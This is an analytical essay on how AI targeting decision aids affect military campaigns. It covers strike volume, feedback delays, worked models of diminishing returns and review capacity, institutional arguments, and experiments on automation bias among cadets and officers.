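Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, asks what happens when AI targeting software is right, whereas most public worry concerns its mistakes. The law of war does not oblige an army to attack every lawful target. In practice armies spare many of them, sometimes for moral or political reasons and sometimes because they cannot find and strike them all.

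Decision aids weaken that last limit. Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, contrasts a human-led process that identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year with a system that generates 50 a day, more than 180 times as many. At that rate, destruction can grow enormously without anyone breaking the law. The argument doesn't depend on officers approving targets carelessly, and Shereshevsky doubts, partly because of his own experiment, that they defer to machines as readily as other scholars assume.

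His concern is humanitarian, but the scarcity of targets also helped strategy. A staff that can strike only 100 targets a year has to argue about which ones matter, and so has to discuss what the campaign is for. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force officer and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, made a similar point at the Council on Foreign Relations panel *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*. He said that in every American conflict, after about two weeks of working through the planned list, commanders start hearing demands to find more targets. He responded to the boast that US forces were hitting a thousand targets a day by asking, "It's to do what?" He said ten might be enough if they were the ten that brought down the regime.

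Shereshevsky calls his argument theory, not a finding. He leaves open whether armies in bitter urban wars would destroy much less without decision aids. Vietnam gives some reason to doubt that they would. Moïse notes that the United States dropped more bombs on South Vietnam than it and Britain together dropped on the whole European theatre in the Second World War. This was decades before anything like Maven existed. The mechanism should matter most where a shortage of known targets was holding a force back. A longer target list changes little if the force is short of aircraft or munitions, or if its leaders were already unwilling to strike more.

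### Acting before the results arrive

Faster approval also lets a force make more strikes within the feedback delay. At the Council on Foreign Relations panel, Shanahan said that approving a newly found target can take single-digit minutes, while the political effects still take weeks or months. A force that makes *r* strikes a day with a delay of *d* days will make *r* × *d* strikes before it learns the political effects of the first. A decision aid raises *r* but leaves most of *d* unchanged. At 300 strikes a day and a delay of six weeks, the force will have made 12,600 strikes before getting that feedback.

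Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, cite research by Condra and colleagues that links civilian deaths caused by counterinsurgent forces in Afghanistan to more insurgent violence over the following six weeks to six months. The research did not find this pattern in Iraq.

Dell and Querubin studied an early decision aid. During the Vietnam War, an American mainframe combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy into a single score from 1 (very insecure) to 5. Air Force planners used the score as one of several factors when allocating each week's planned bombing missions. The computer rounded the score to a whole number before printing it, so a hamlet that scored 2.49 appeared as a 2 and a nearly identical one that scored 2.51 appeared as a 3.

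Planners bombed hamlets just below these thresholds more than hamlets just above them. Since the two groups were otherwise alike, the rounding created something close to a randomised trial. Dell and Querubin estimate the effects of going from no bombing to the average amount:

| Outcome | Change in probability |
|---|---|
| A local guerrilla squad exists (average 38 percent) | Up 27 percentage points |
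| The insurgents' political organisation is active | Up 25 points |
| Insurgents attack local forces, officials or civilians | Up 9 points |
| The local government collects taxes | Down 25 points |

The United States wanted a South Vietnamese government that could survive without massive US support, but bombing near populated areas moved the country away from that goal. Bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its score the next quarter and made further bombing more likely.

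Planners allocated missions weekly but received new scores quarterly, so they went through about 13 rounds of bombing per update. Delay was only part of the problem, because the harm from the bombing appeared in the data as enemy strength, which looked like a reason to bomb again. Faster scoring would therefore have sent the aircraft back sooner. To break the loop, someone had to ask whether the bombing itself was causing the insecurity.

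Dell and Querubin also cite contrary evidence from Jason Lyall, who found that Chechen villages suffered far fewer insurgent attacks after Russian forces shelled them. Both studies concern guerrillas who lived among civilians, so they offer little evidence about strikes on an isolated bridge or a warship.

Advocates of speed answer that a fast force can also learn fast. Ayish and Fox (2026), in *What the Pentagon Can Learn from the IDF*, praise the Israeli military for linking training, doctrine and operations through feedback loops, so that units apply lessons from one front to another in near-real time. This works well when a day's fighting is enough to show the result, such as which drone tactic gets through. It helps much less with learning how a population or a government will respond, because the army can't control how long that response takes.

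Sometimes nobody collects the feedback. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a human or a machine decides matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". A force that does not assess the effects of its AI-assisted operations cannot tell whether its tools are improving or worsening results.

### Where the saved hours go

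Proponents hope that staffs will spend the time they save on thinking, but that depends on how many targets their commander asks for. Suppose an army has 20 targeting officers who each work ten hours a day, 200 hours in all. Without software, each target takes four hours of work, so preparing 40 targets takes 160 hours and leaves 40 to discuss whether the campaign is working. A decision aid cuts the work to half an hour per target. If the commander still wants 40 targets, the officers need only 20 hours and have 180 left for discussion. If the commander asks for 400, processing takes all 200 hours and the discussion stops.

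Council on Foreign Relations panellist Shanahan used to say that AI would give analysts and weapons planners more time to review their work. He is no longer sure, because the pressure "to do more, do more, do more" has become so intense. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* lists lighter workloads for analysts among AI's existing benefits. Both may be right, since analysts can spend less effort on each target while the number of targets rises.

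How an army saves time also matters. In *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War* (2026), Feldstein separates two kinds of friction in the old process. Copying target data between spreadsheets wasted time. Requiring a signature before a target moved to the next phase was a deliberate pause in which somebody could object. An army that measures only elapsed time will count both as delay and remove both.

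Feldstein is particularly worried about a Pentagon goal, set in 2024, of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. He gives this as one decision every 72 seconds, while Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, puts it at under four seconds. A single queue of 1,000 decisions an hour allows 3.6 seconds each, so the 72-second figure is right only if 20 people work in parallel and each makes 50 decisions. Neither figure measures the time actually spent on a target, because analysts may have studied it for months before an officer approves it. But the goal leaves little time to consider a late doubt. Feldstein argues that with about 70 seconds per target, the process favours approval even when confidence is low.

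### A worked example of diminishing returns

An invented example shows how these mechanisms could turn a useful tool into a harmful one. Suppose a force ranks its targets from best to worst and strikes them in that order. Striking the *n*th target contributes 10 × exp(−*n*/500) towards the end state, in arbitrary units. The first strike contributes almost 10, the 500th about 3.7 and the 2,000th about 0.2. Every strike also sets the force back 1 unit through munitions used, civilian harm and retaliation.

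Adding up the worth of the first *n* targets gives very nearly 5,000 × (1 − exp(−*n*/500)). Subtracting the cost gives the net value:

5,000 × (1 − exp(−*n*/500)) − *n*

| Strikes | Worth of the next target | Total worth | Total cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4.5 | 2,753 | 400 | 2,353 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 4,323 | 1,000 | 3,323 |
| 1,151 | 1.0 | 4,500 | 1,151 | 3,349 |
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 4,908 | 2,000 | 2,908 |
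| 5,000 | less than 0.001 | 5,000 | 5,000 | about 0 |

Net value peaks when the value of the next target equals the cost of striking it. That happens when 10 × exp(−*n*/500) equals 1, so *n* is 500 times the natural logarithm of 10, or about 1,151 strikes. By 5,000 strikes, net value has fallen back to about zero.

Total worth never falls as the number of strikes rises, so a staff that briefed only the strike count and the damage to the enemy would report progress through all 5,000 strikes.

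The example also shows why a decision aid can be valuable. If the old staff could manage only 400 strikes, an aid that lets it reach 1,151 adds almost 1,000 units. The force ends up worse off than before only if it goes past about 2,620 strikes. If better intelligence spared civilians and so halved the harm from each strike, the best stopping point would rise to about 1,500.

In real campaigns, targets depend on one another, enemies repair what they lose, and one strike too many may bring sudden retaliation. No military staff knows in advance how the benefits and risks will change with each additional strike.

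### Why a commander might not stop

In this model, high capacity does not harm a commander who can see the costs, because that commander stops at 1,151. The case against volume therefore holds only if the costs are hidden or someone rewards volume.

Suppose the commander sees the munitions used, which make up a fifth of the cost, but not the civilian harm or the retaliation. Each strike then appears to cost 0.2 units, and the commander continues to about 1,956 strikes. The true net value is 2,944, about 12 percent below the peak. Rewards can do more damage than this missing information. If superiors credit the commander with 1 unit or more per strike, the credit covers the whole cost, and the commander has no reason to stop before running out of targets or bombs.

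Both conditions are plausible today. Retaliation and political anger arrive late and have many causes, so a daily briefing can easily omit them. The Pentagon has also weakened one of the offices that might uncover these costs. According to the online magazine War on the Rocks, Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office by about half in May 2025, and no part of the department can independently evaluate generative AI on the scale it needs. As for rewards, the department's AI strategy treats cycle time and adoption as decisive, and Talbert warns of institutions where "every metric rewards momentum and none rewards deliberation". This is evidence of pressure, but it falls short of the Vietnam record, in which officers' promotions depended on the count.

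The strongest argument for speed is that people also die when targeting is slow. An enemy artillery battery that waits three days on a target list keeps firing in the meantime, and people in an occupied province may suffer for as long as the war lasts. Talbert concedes that "in peer conflict, slow can be dead", and Gallitelli, who warns about numbers, still ranks the relative speed of decisions among the most critical capabilities in war.

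The model can include this by subtracting another 20 units for each day of war and assuming that the war lasts exactly as long as the strikes do. A force that makes 10 strikes a day then does best to stop at about 600 strikes and gains roughly 1,700 units. A force that makes 300 a day does best to stop at about 1,120 and gains nearly 3,300 units, almost twice as much.

That is a good argument for reaching the right number of strikes quickly, but not for exceeding it. It also assumes that the war ends when the strikes do. CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, observes that modern wars are seldom swift and rarely end decisively. At 300 strikes a day, the fast force reaches its best stopping point on the fourth day, long before it can observe any political effect. Its commander would have to know in advance roughly where to stop, which requires judging how the enemy government will respond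 to force. If that government will keep its claim to the province however much it loses, even the best target may not be worth striking, which would make the right number of strikes zero.

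## The case that policy and institutions decide, not the software

If a government has not decided what its strikes are for, its military staff cannot know where to stop, however fast they work. A third group of writers therefore focuses on the people who set the software's goals and act on its output, rather than on the software. They think a decision aid neither wins nor loses wars, and mostly leads an organisation to do more of what it was already doing.

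### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

*Prediction and Judgment* (2022), an article in *International Security* by Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, gives the fullest version of this view. Goldfarb studies the economics of AI, and Lindsay is a former US Navy intelligence officer who teaches international relations. Their earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as estimating from a blurred image that the shape under a net is a fuel truck. Judgment means deciding what each possible outcome is worth. In war, it covers a campaign's objectives and the limits on it, such as rules of engagement.

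Machine learning has made predictions easier to produce. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to increase demand for judgment, because someone has to decide what to do about each new prediction. If a commander can set a rule for that decision in advance, as in missile defence, software can apply the rule thousands of times. If the decision depends on the case, people throughout the organisation have to make more judgment calls than before.

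Prediction therefore helps most where data are good and aims are clear. Georgia Tech's account of the 2022 article gives the example of the mining company Rio Tinto, whose self-driving trucks do a simple job with plentiful maps and traffic data. Military supply and administration come closest to those conditions. Intelligence work has plenty of data but disputed goals, so people must keep guiding the software. Strategy and command usually lack both good data and settled goals.

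An invented example shows how much depends on the aim. Suppose half the bridges in the border province are supply routes for the occupying army and the other half carry mostly civilians. The government wants to starve the occupier, so destroying a supply bridge is worth 10 units. Destroying a civilian bridge costs 14, and leaving a bridge alone is worth nothing. Software labels each bridge correctly with probability *q*, and the army strikes those labelled as supply routes. The average value per bridge is

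0.5 × *q* × 10 − 0.5 × (1 − *q*) × 14 = 12*q* − 7

This is positive once *q* passes about 58 percent. Below that, the army does better to ignore the software.

Now suppose the government really wants the occupier to go home, and the occupier's troops would leave over the same supply bridges. Destroying a bridge then loses 10 units instead of gaining 10. If nobody tells the staff, they strike the same bridges as before, and the average value falls to 2*q* − 7.

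| Accuracy of the labels | Value per bridge if the aim is to starve the occupier | Value per bridge if the aim is to let the occupier leave |
|---|---|---|
| Too low to use, so no strikes | 0 | 0 |
| 60 percent | 0.2 | −5.8 |
| 90 percent | 3.8 | −5.2 |
| 100 percent | 5.0 | −5.0 |

Even perfect labels lose 5 units per bridge when the staff is working towards the wrong aim.

Goldfarb and Lindsay also doubt that AI will make wars shorter. An enemy facing software that solves one problem well has reason to change the problem. It can feed the software false data, move its supplies among civilians, or try to split the government from its allies. They think such wars could drag on without a clear result.

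The bread-and-butter argument shows that better prediction makes judgment more valuable, but an army that buys AI prediction tools does not gain more people with good judgment. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats judgment as a limited stock that fatigue and overload run down, and adds that "a nap is sometimes the operationally sound decision". In the formal model behind the economics, from *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019), better prediction raises the value of judgment only while judgment is not too difficult, and in war it often is.

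### What newer software changes

Goldfarb and Lindsay were writing about software that classifies and estimates. They expected people to keep choosing which data to collect and which predictions to make. That assumption is weaker for language-model agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal.

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, describes a commander who tells an AI agent that a hostage may be in one of several trucks and asks which one. The agent compares the camera feeds and could direct another sensor to look again. If ordered to keep control of the air over a sector, the agent would set its own smaller goals and reorder them when a new aircraft appeared on radar. Deciding what matters next is judgment in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. Davidovic concedes that nobody outside the armed forces knows how far such uses have gone, but quotes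 the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which calls for agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

Lindsay has kept to the original conclusion. In an article that Georgia Tech (2026) republished during the war with Iran, Lindsay argues that AI systems have no values or commitments about what happens in the world, and that "Commanders still command." This argument is a good defence of the claim that people choose what a war is for, but it is less convincing about the many small choices through which a staff turns that purpose into a list of targets, because an AI agent can now make some of them. A vague aim then becomes more dangerous, since the agent will interpret it and the commander may never see how.

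### Reasoning about a situation that has not happened before

Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* that software cannot do the kind of reasoning command requires. In their view, machine learning works by induction, which generalises from past cases, while command needs abduction, which looks for the explanation that best fits a particular set of facts.

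Suppose truck traffic over a bridge halves overnight. In earlier wars, such a drop may usually have meant a fuel shortage, but this time the enemy might be preparing to leave, have opened a rail line, or be staging a deception. Each explanation calls for a different decision, and counting past cases does not show which one is true. Hunter and Bowen conclude that neither more data nor more computing power will make AI fit for tactical or strategic command. In an interview with the podcast Angry Planet, they extend this conclusion to choosing targets, which they treat as a command decision.

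Gallitelli retells an apocryphal story to illustrate the point about data. During the Vietnam War, American officials fed all their data into a computer on a Friday, asked when they would win, and returned on Monday to find a card that read, "You won in 1965."

Models in 2026 do better than that. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested several models on news reports from the first days of the Iran war, which began after the models' training data ended. The obvious precedent was a short, contained war in June 2025. Several models' answers departed from it, on the grounds that Iran's leaders had already survived one attack and would now be less cautious. The answers were weakest on ambiguous politics, and the findings rest largely on the researchers' own reading of the responses. Still, if the models could only extend past patterns, their answers should have followed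 that precedent.

Other evidence favours Hunter and Bowen. In *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), models had to name the group behind a cyberattack as evidence arrived over four to six turns, and they rarely revised their first answer. That habit would be dangerous in a system advising a commander. But Salimi and colleagues used mostly smaller or cheaper models and turned their built-in reasoning off or down to the minimum for this task, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest systems.

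Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) give the best philosophical defence in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing*. They argue that a language model produces plausible explanations because its training text is full of them, and that it does not check them against the world. They make an exception for models connected to other systems that do the checking. An agent that can order another drone flight over the bridge is arguably an example.

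Hunter and Bowen's more modest point, that past data may not settle a new situation, is easier to defend than the claim that machine learning can never perform abduction (inferring the best explanation for what is observed), which now looks too strong. The limits of past data affect human generals as well as software. The institutional view does not depend on the stronger claim, because even if a model correctly explains why the trucks have stopped, the government must still decide whether it wants to starve the occupier or get it to leave.

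### Who answers for the strike

Practitioners tend to argue from command responsibility. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), by US Army Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, cites the Army's targeting manual, FM 3-60, which makes commanders the final authority on targets and on how much risk to accept. Analysts and lawyers still review each strike beforehand, and the commander remains responsible even when software helps find the target. On this view, a review of a strike that went wrong should examine the process the commander runs.

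Fecteau applies this to the American missile that hit a school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war, and thinks outdated intelligence was the likely cause. Lindsay lists earlier disasters that support the general point. An American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because of intelligence mistakes. Lindsay also suspects that lax Israeli rules of engagement explain more of the civilian deaths in Gaza than deference to software does.

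However, knowing who is responsible for a decision does not show who or what shaped it. A colonel who approves two hundred strikes in a day is as responsible for each as one who approves a single strike, but cannot have given each as much thought. In Fecteau's own account, people reviewed the Minab strike and let it through. Fecteau also warns that machine recommendations can push reviewers towards groupthink.

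### Clearer aims instead of slower software

Governments made poor strategic decisions in wars long before they had AI. In 1950 the United States and its allies went to war to drive the North Korean army out of South Korea, and did so in about three months. They then set out to unify Korea. China intervened, and the war went on until 1953, when it ended with a front line not far from the original border. American forces had much the same weapons and staffs in October 1950 as in September, but their aim had changed, and with it the enemy they had to fight.

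If the institutional view is right, a government that slowed its targeting software would still pursue the same mistaken policy, but with fewer strikes. It would do better to state what it wants and what it would accept, and make sure that the people who guide the software understand both. Goldfarb and Lindsay think even junior personnel will need to follow the politics of a war. On this view, spending on software alone would bring disappointing results. Feldstein, who criticises the fixation on speed, agrees on that point, and on a Lawfare podcast described AI targeting as a combination of surveillance, data systems and strike forces that takes decades and billions of dollars to build.

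This advice goes too far in cases like the bridge example, where the army had the wrong aim and did the least harm when its software was too poor to use. Slower targeting can limit the damage until someone corrects the aim. Clear aims may also be hard to get, because leaders sometimes keep them vague to avoid splitting their allies or their own cabinet.

### Do the tools change the policy?

The main objection is that software and policy are not separate. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, stresses that decision aids shape what commanders see and how quickly they act. If the screens in a headquarters show targets all day, the staff will probably talk about targets. The Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint* raises the related worry that if commanders at every level consult the same AI, an army that believes in delegating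 decisions may end up centralising them in an imperfect model.

Software can also make a policy look easier to carry out by reducing the staff it needs. A leader who would refuse a bombing campaign that needed 2,000 targeting staff might agree to one that needed 20. Goldfarb and Lindsay's own economic reasoning supports this, because when an input gets cheaper, demand tends to rise for whatever people make with it.

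Defenders of the institutional view can reply that leaders still decide what to buy, what the screens show and whether a low price is a good reason to fight. Lindsay accepts that AI can amplify an organisation's biases, but those biases exist before the AI is introduced.

The reply is fair, but it can explain away almost anything, since somebody in an institution approved every tool. A useful test is a case where the tool changes and the institution does not. The hamlet scores that Dell and Querubin studied in Vietnam come close, because the computer's rounding changed where the bombs fell while the policy stayed the same. But policymakers had already decided on a large bombing campaign, and better rounding would not have ended it.

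### What each view predicts

The three views differ most clearly in what they expect when throughput rises.

| View | If the aims are clear | If the aims are unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Speed wins | The force reaches its end state sooner | The force still gains, because the enemy can no longer respond in time |
| Volume crowds out judgment | Results improve at first, then worsen as strikes outrun assessment | Results worsen quickly, because nobody has time to notice that the aim is missing |
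| Policy and institutions decide | Results improve where the data are good | Strikes increase, but the end state comes no closer |

A fast campaign that reached a lasting settlement despite unclear aims would be evidence for speed, while the critics of volume would be supported by a campaign with clear aims that did worse as its target list grew. The institutional view is the hardest of the three to disprove, because almost any aim looks unclear after a defeat. A fair test has to judge the aims by what leaders said before the result was known, checking whether they named conditions that an outsider could verify and kept to them once the fighting began.

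## Can people still judge recommendations at high volume?

All three views depend on a person who judges what the software recommends. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point out that a decision aid's false identification does harm only if a person acts on it. They also warn that the person may come to passively approve whatever the system recommends.

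Reviewers can accept bad recommendations because of automation bias, or dismiss good ones because of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject software's advice even when there is good reason to rely on it.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's rule-based software had to distinguish aircraft from missiles and friends from enemies, and it misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars.

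In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. The automated tracking and the system for recognising friendly aircraft went wrong, and the Army's established practice was to default to the automated settings. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* counts the shootdowns among the most tragic consequences of automation bias. That is fair, but an operator who follows the unit's normal procedure may not personally tend to over-trust machines. If the procedure relies too heavily on the software, training individual operators to be sceptical will not fix the problem.

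Too little trust in a decision aid can be just as deadly. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favor of their own, which was wrong.

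In both cases the crews were short of time, but neither had a long queue of recommendations. The accidents show that trained people can misjudge a machine's advice under pressure, but not how often this happens or whether it gets worse as the number of recommendations rises.

### Experiments on the public and on cadets

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and had to say whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, with more of the aircraft hidden in the last five.

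In most rounds, participants gave a first answer and then received advice, which they could follow or ignore. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", each described as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. Horowitz and Kahn also randomised whether the advice was right. In the control condition, participants received no advice and kept their first answer.

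People who knew the least about AI changed their answers after getting AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a modest background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. However, changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, and these percentages include changes made after both right and wrong advice.

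Kahn and colleagues separated the two by repeating the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The main analysis covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the answer by eye.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
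|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77 percent | 52 percent |
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9 percent | 9.0 percent |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4 percent | 45.1 percent |

The third row understates the risk of following wrong advice, because it gives a share of all rounds and the advice was right in about half of them. In a separate analysis limited to wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent.

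The last row seems to overstate algorithm aversion. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 rounds should have included AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it appears to include rounds in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice. A cadet whose first answer was correct and who kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice. These totals cannot support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups.

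The difference in automation bias is better supported, though its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and in high-stakes decisions helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. The public did little better than chance during practice, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets' advantage remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. But fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and in the three years between the surveys ChatGPT was released and the public gained a great deal of experience with AI.

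Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or machine, was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues read this as well-calibrated trust, which it might be in a real headquarters. In the experiment, however, the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so the cadets were responding to a label unrelated to accuracy.

Real decision aids should be right far more often than half the time, which could make their errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. Experience may not protect people from these errors. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* contrasts two studies. In one, inexperienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's reading of a mammogram.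 In the other, experienced pilots more often failed to act when their automation gave no warning.

The closest test to real targeting is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Shereshevsky. They built a replica of a working military decision aid and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians were likely to die. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limits.

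This is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers automatically defer to machines, but weaker evidence about what they do on an ordinary shift. A reader's comment on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post about the study, suggests that people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching. The study's main comparisons also concern the source of the information, the expected civilian harm and the explanations on the screen, not the number of strikes a person has to judge.

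### What senior officers say they trust

The people who will decide how to use these systems are older and more senior than cadets. In *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from whose ranks the United States draws its generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI system in a large war. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the system's precision and autonomy and the numbers of civilians killed and soldiers saved. Officers rated their trust in each system, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

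Civilian deaths affected trust most, with the highest level cutting it by 0.31 compared with a system that killed at most two civilians. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 over moderate precision, and full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with shared human-machine control. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 over no regulation, but adoption of the same technology by China or Russia had no measurable effect. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

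Lushenko presents this as evidence about strategic-level decisions, such as whether to escalate a war, but the scenario described Army forces adopting a new military technology. Officers were not asked to weigh a machine's advice on escalating or ending a war. Lushenko tested strategic decisions more directly in a separate survey experiment that same month. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko 2023) reports that trust was 18.8 percent lower than in a baseline group when AI made strategic decisions under machine oversight. Trust was 10.5 percent lower with human oversight, though the statistical support for that result was weaker.

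Officers in that survey also supported battlefield AI under machine supervision more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to adopt such systems because they expect future wars to reward speed. If so, their scepticism gives less protection than it seems to, because an officer who doubts a system may still approve its purchase and then its recommendations. The officers were a convenience sample, and Lushenko notes that the survey did not reproduce the lost sleep and anxiety of a crisis. It also recorded attitudes and did not test how well officers judge targets after reviewing many in one shift.

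### How review time runs out

Suppose a decision aid produces 1,000 recommendations a day, and each takes 30 minutes to review properly. If 20 reviewers each work a 12-hour shift without breaks, they have 240 hours in total, or 14.4 minutes per recommendation. They could properly review only 480 of the 1,000.

Suppose also that 5 percent of the recommendations are wrong, and that a 30-minute review catches 80 percent of the errors while a 14.4-minute review catches 40 percent. For simplicity, assume that reviewers never reject a correct recommendation.

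| | Hurried review, 20 people | Full review, 20 people | Full review, 42 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations reviewed | 1,000 | 480 | 1,000 |
| Minutes for each | 14.4 | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong recommendations among them | 50 | 24 | 50 |
| Errors that pass | 30 | about 5 | 10 |
| Correct recommendations approved | 950 | 456 | 950 |

When the same 20 people hurry, they approve about six times as many errors. They also approve 494 more correct recommendations, or roughly 20 for each extra error. That may be a good trade if an error means a wasted shell in an empty field, but a terrible one if it means a strike on a full school. The trade also looks worse if the staff reviews its most important targets first, because the extra 494 are then the least valuable.

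In the last column, full review of every recommendation takes 42 people, 22 more than the force has. An army that once needed 2,000 people for its targeting and now needs 20 could add those 22, so high volume does not by itself rule out careful review. But the force would have to give up part of its staff savings, and the number of reviewers would have to grow with the software's output.

More accurate software would help too. If only 1 percent of recommendations were wrong, there would be ten errors a day. Even if reviewers grew complacent and caught only a fifth of them, eight would pass instead of 30.

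The catch rates are guesses, and real reviews may be much shorter than 14 minutes. Press reports, since disputed, said reviews of targets from Israel's Lavender system took as little as 20 seconds. Extra time also doesn't help if the evidence is out of date, as it probably was before the Minab school strike. Checking for errors also doesn't settle whether to strike a genuine target at all. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* makes this point about software that correctly identifies enemy soldiers but misses the reasons for sparing them.

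### Proportionality under time pressure

The law of war's proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage the commander expects. Lawyers ask what a reasonable military commander would have decided with the information available at the time. No formula converts civilian lives into military advantage, so the commander has to weigh them case by case, which is hard to do quickly.

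Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that speed and scale push commanders towards replacing judgments of proportionality with a number. The United States and some of its allies have used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", a limit on expected civilian deaths below which a strike may go ahead without higher approval. Suppose the limit is five and software predicts that an attack on a bridge will kill four civilians. The attack is within the limit, but four deaths might be proportionate if the enemy's main supply convoy is about to cross and excessive if the enemy has already moved its supplies to the railway. Busy staff can compare the two numbers in a second, but assessing the bridge's military value that day takes much longer.

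Dorsey describes several ways a decision aid could make this worse. Commanders may anchor on the software's first casualty estimate and adjust too little when new information arrives. Long target lists can leave staffs so little time that they skip steps meant to verify each target. Over the years, commanders who mostly follow recommendations may lose the skill to make assessments themselves, including the later assessments that should inform future strikes.

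These mechanisms are plausible, but Dorsey supports them mainly with legal reasoning and research from other fields. Casualty limits are older than today's AI, and they can restrain a force by sending the most dangerous strikes to a more senior officer. Dorsey accepts that decision aids can help protect civilians, for example by giving commanders a better picture of the battlefield. The claim that software cannot handle ambiguity goes too far, since many systems report the uncertainty of their outputs. The concern about time pressure is harder to dismiss, because if a force doubles its targets without adding commanders or lawyers, they can give each proportionality judgment only half as much attention.

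Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a law professor in Jerusalem, have explored numerical limits on AI-assisted strikes. The law could presume that such a strike is illegal if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allow these strikes only against high-value targets. A firm ceiling is easy to apply quickly, but it could tempt the defending side to hide more of its forces among civilians. Armies would also keep arguing about which targets are high-value.

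### Three safeguards and their costs

Talbert proposes three ways to protect human judgment in fast targeting, each of which slows the process on purpose.

The first is that the person who finds a target should not be the one who approves the strike. American forces already tend to work this way when they pursue newly found targets. A separate approver has no stake in the find and may notice what the analyst missed. This takes more people and more time. Small units may have nobody to spare, so Talbert suggests they use a short break or a quick second check instead.

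A second reviewer may not always be the best use of extra staff. In the invented example, 40 people could give every recommendation two 14.4-minute reviews. If each review independently misses 60 percent of errors, both miss 36 percent, so 18 errors pass. If the 40 people instead split the list and spend nearly 29 minutes on each recommendation, about ten errors pass. Two people looking at the same misleading screen will tend to make the same mistake, so double review would probably miss more than 18.

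Talbert also wants software to hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgment. An analyst who sees "94 percent" beside a target may look for reasons to agree. The research that Kahn and colleagues cite supports the general idea, since the designs that best reduce automation bias make people check the software's output for themselves. The same research suggests that poor explanations can increase misplaced trust, so adding text to the screen is not a safe substitute for that check.

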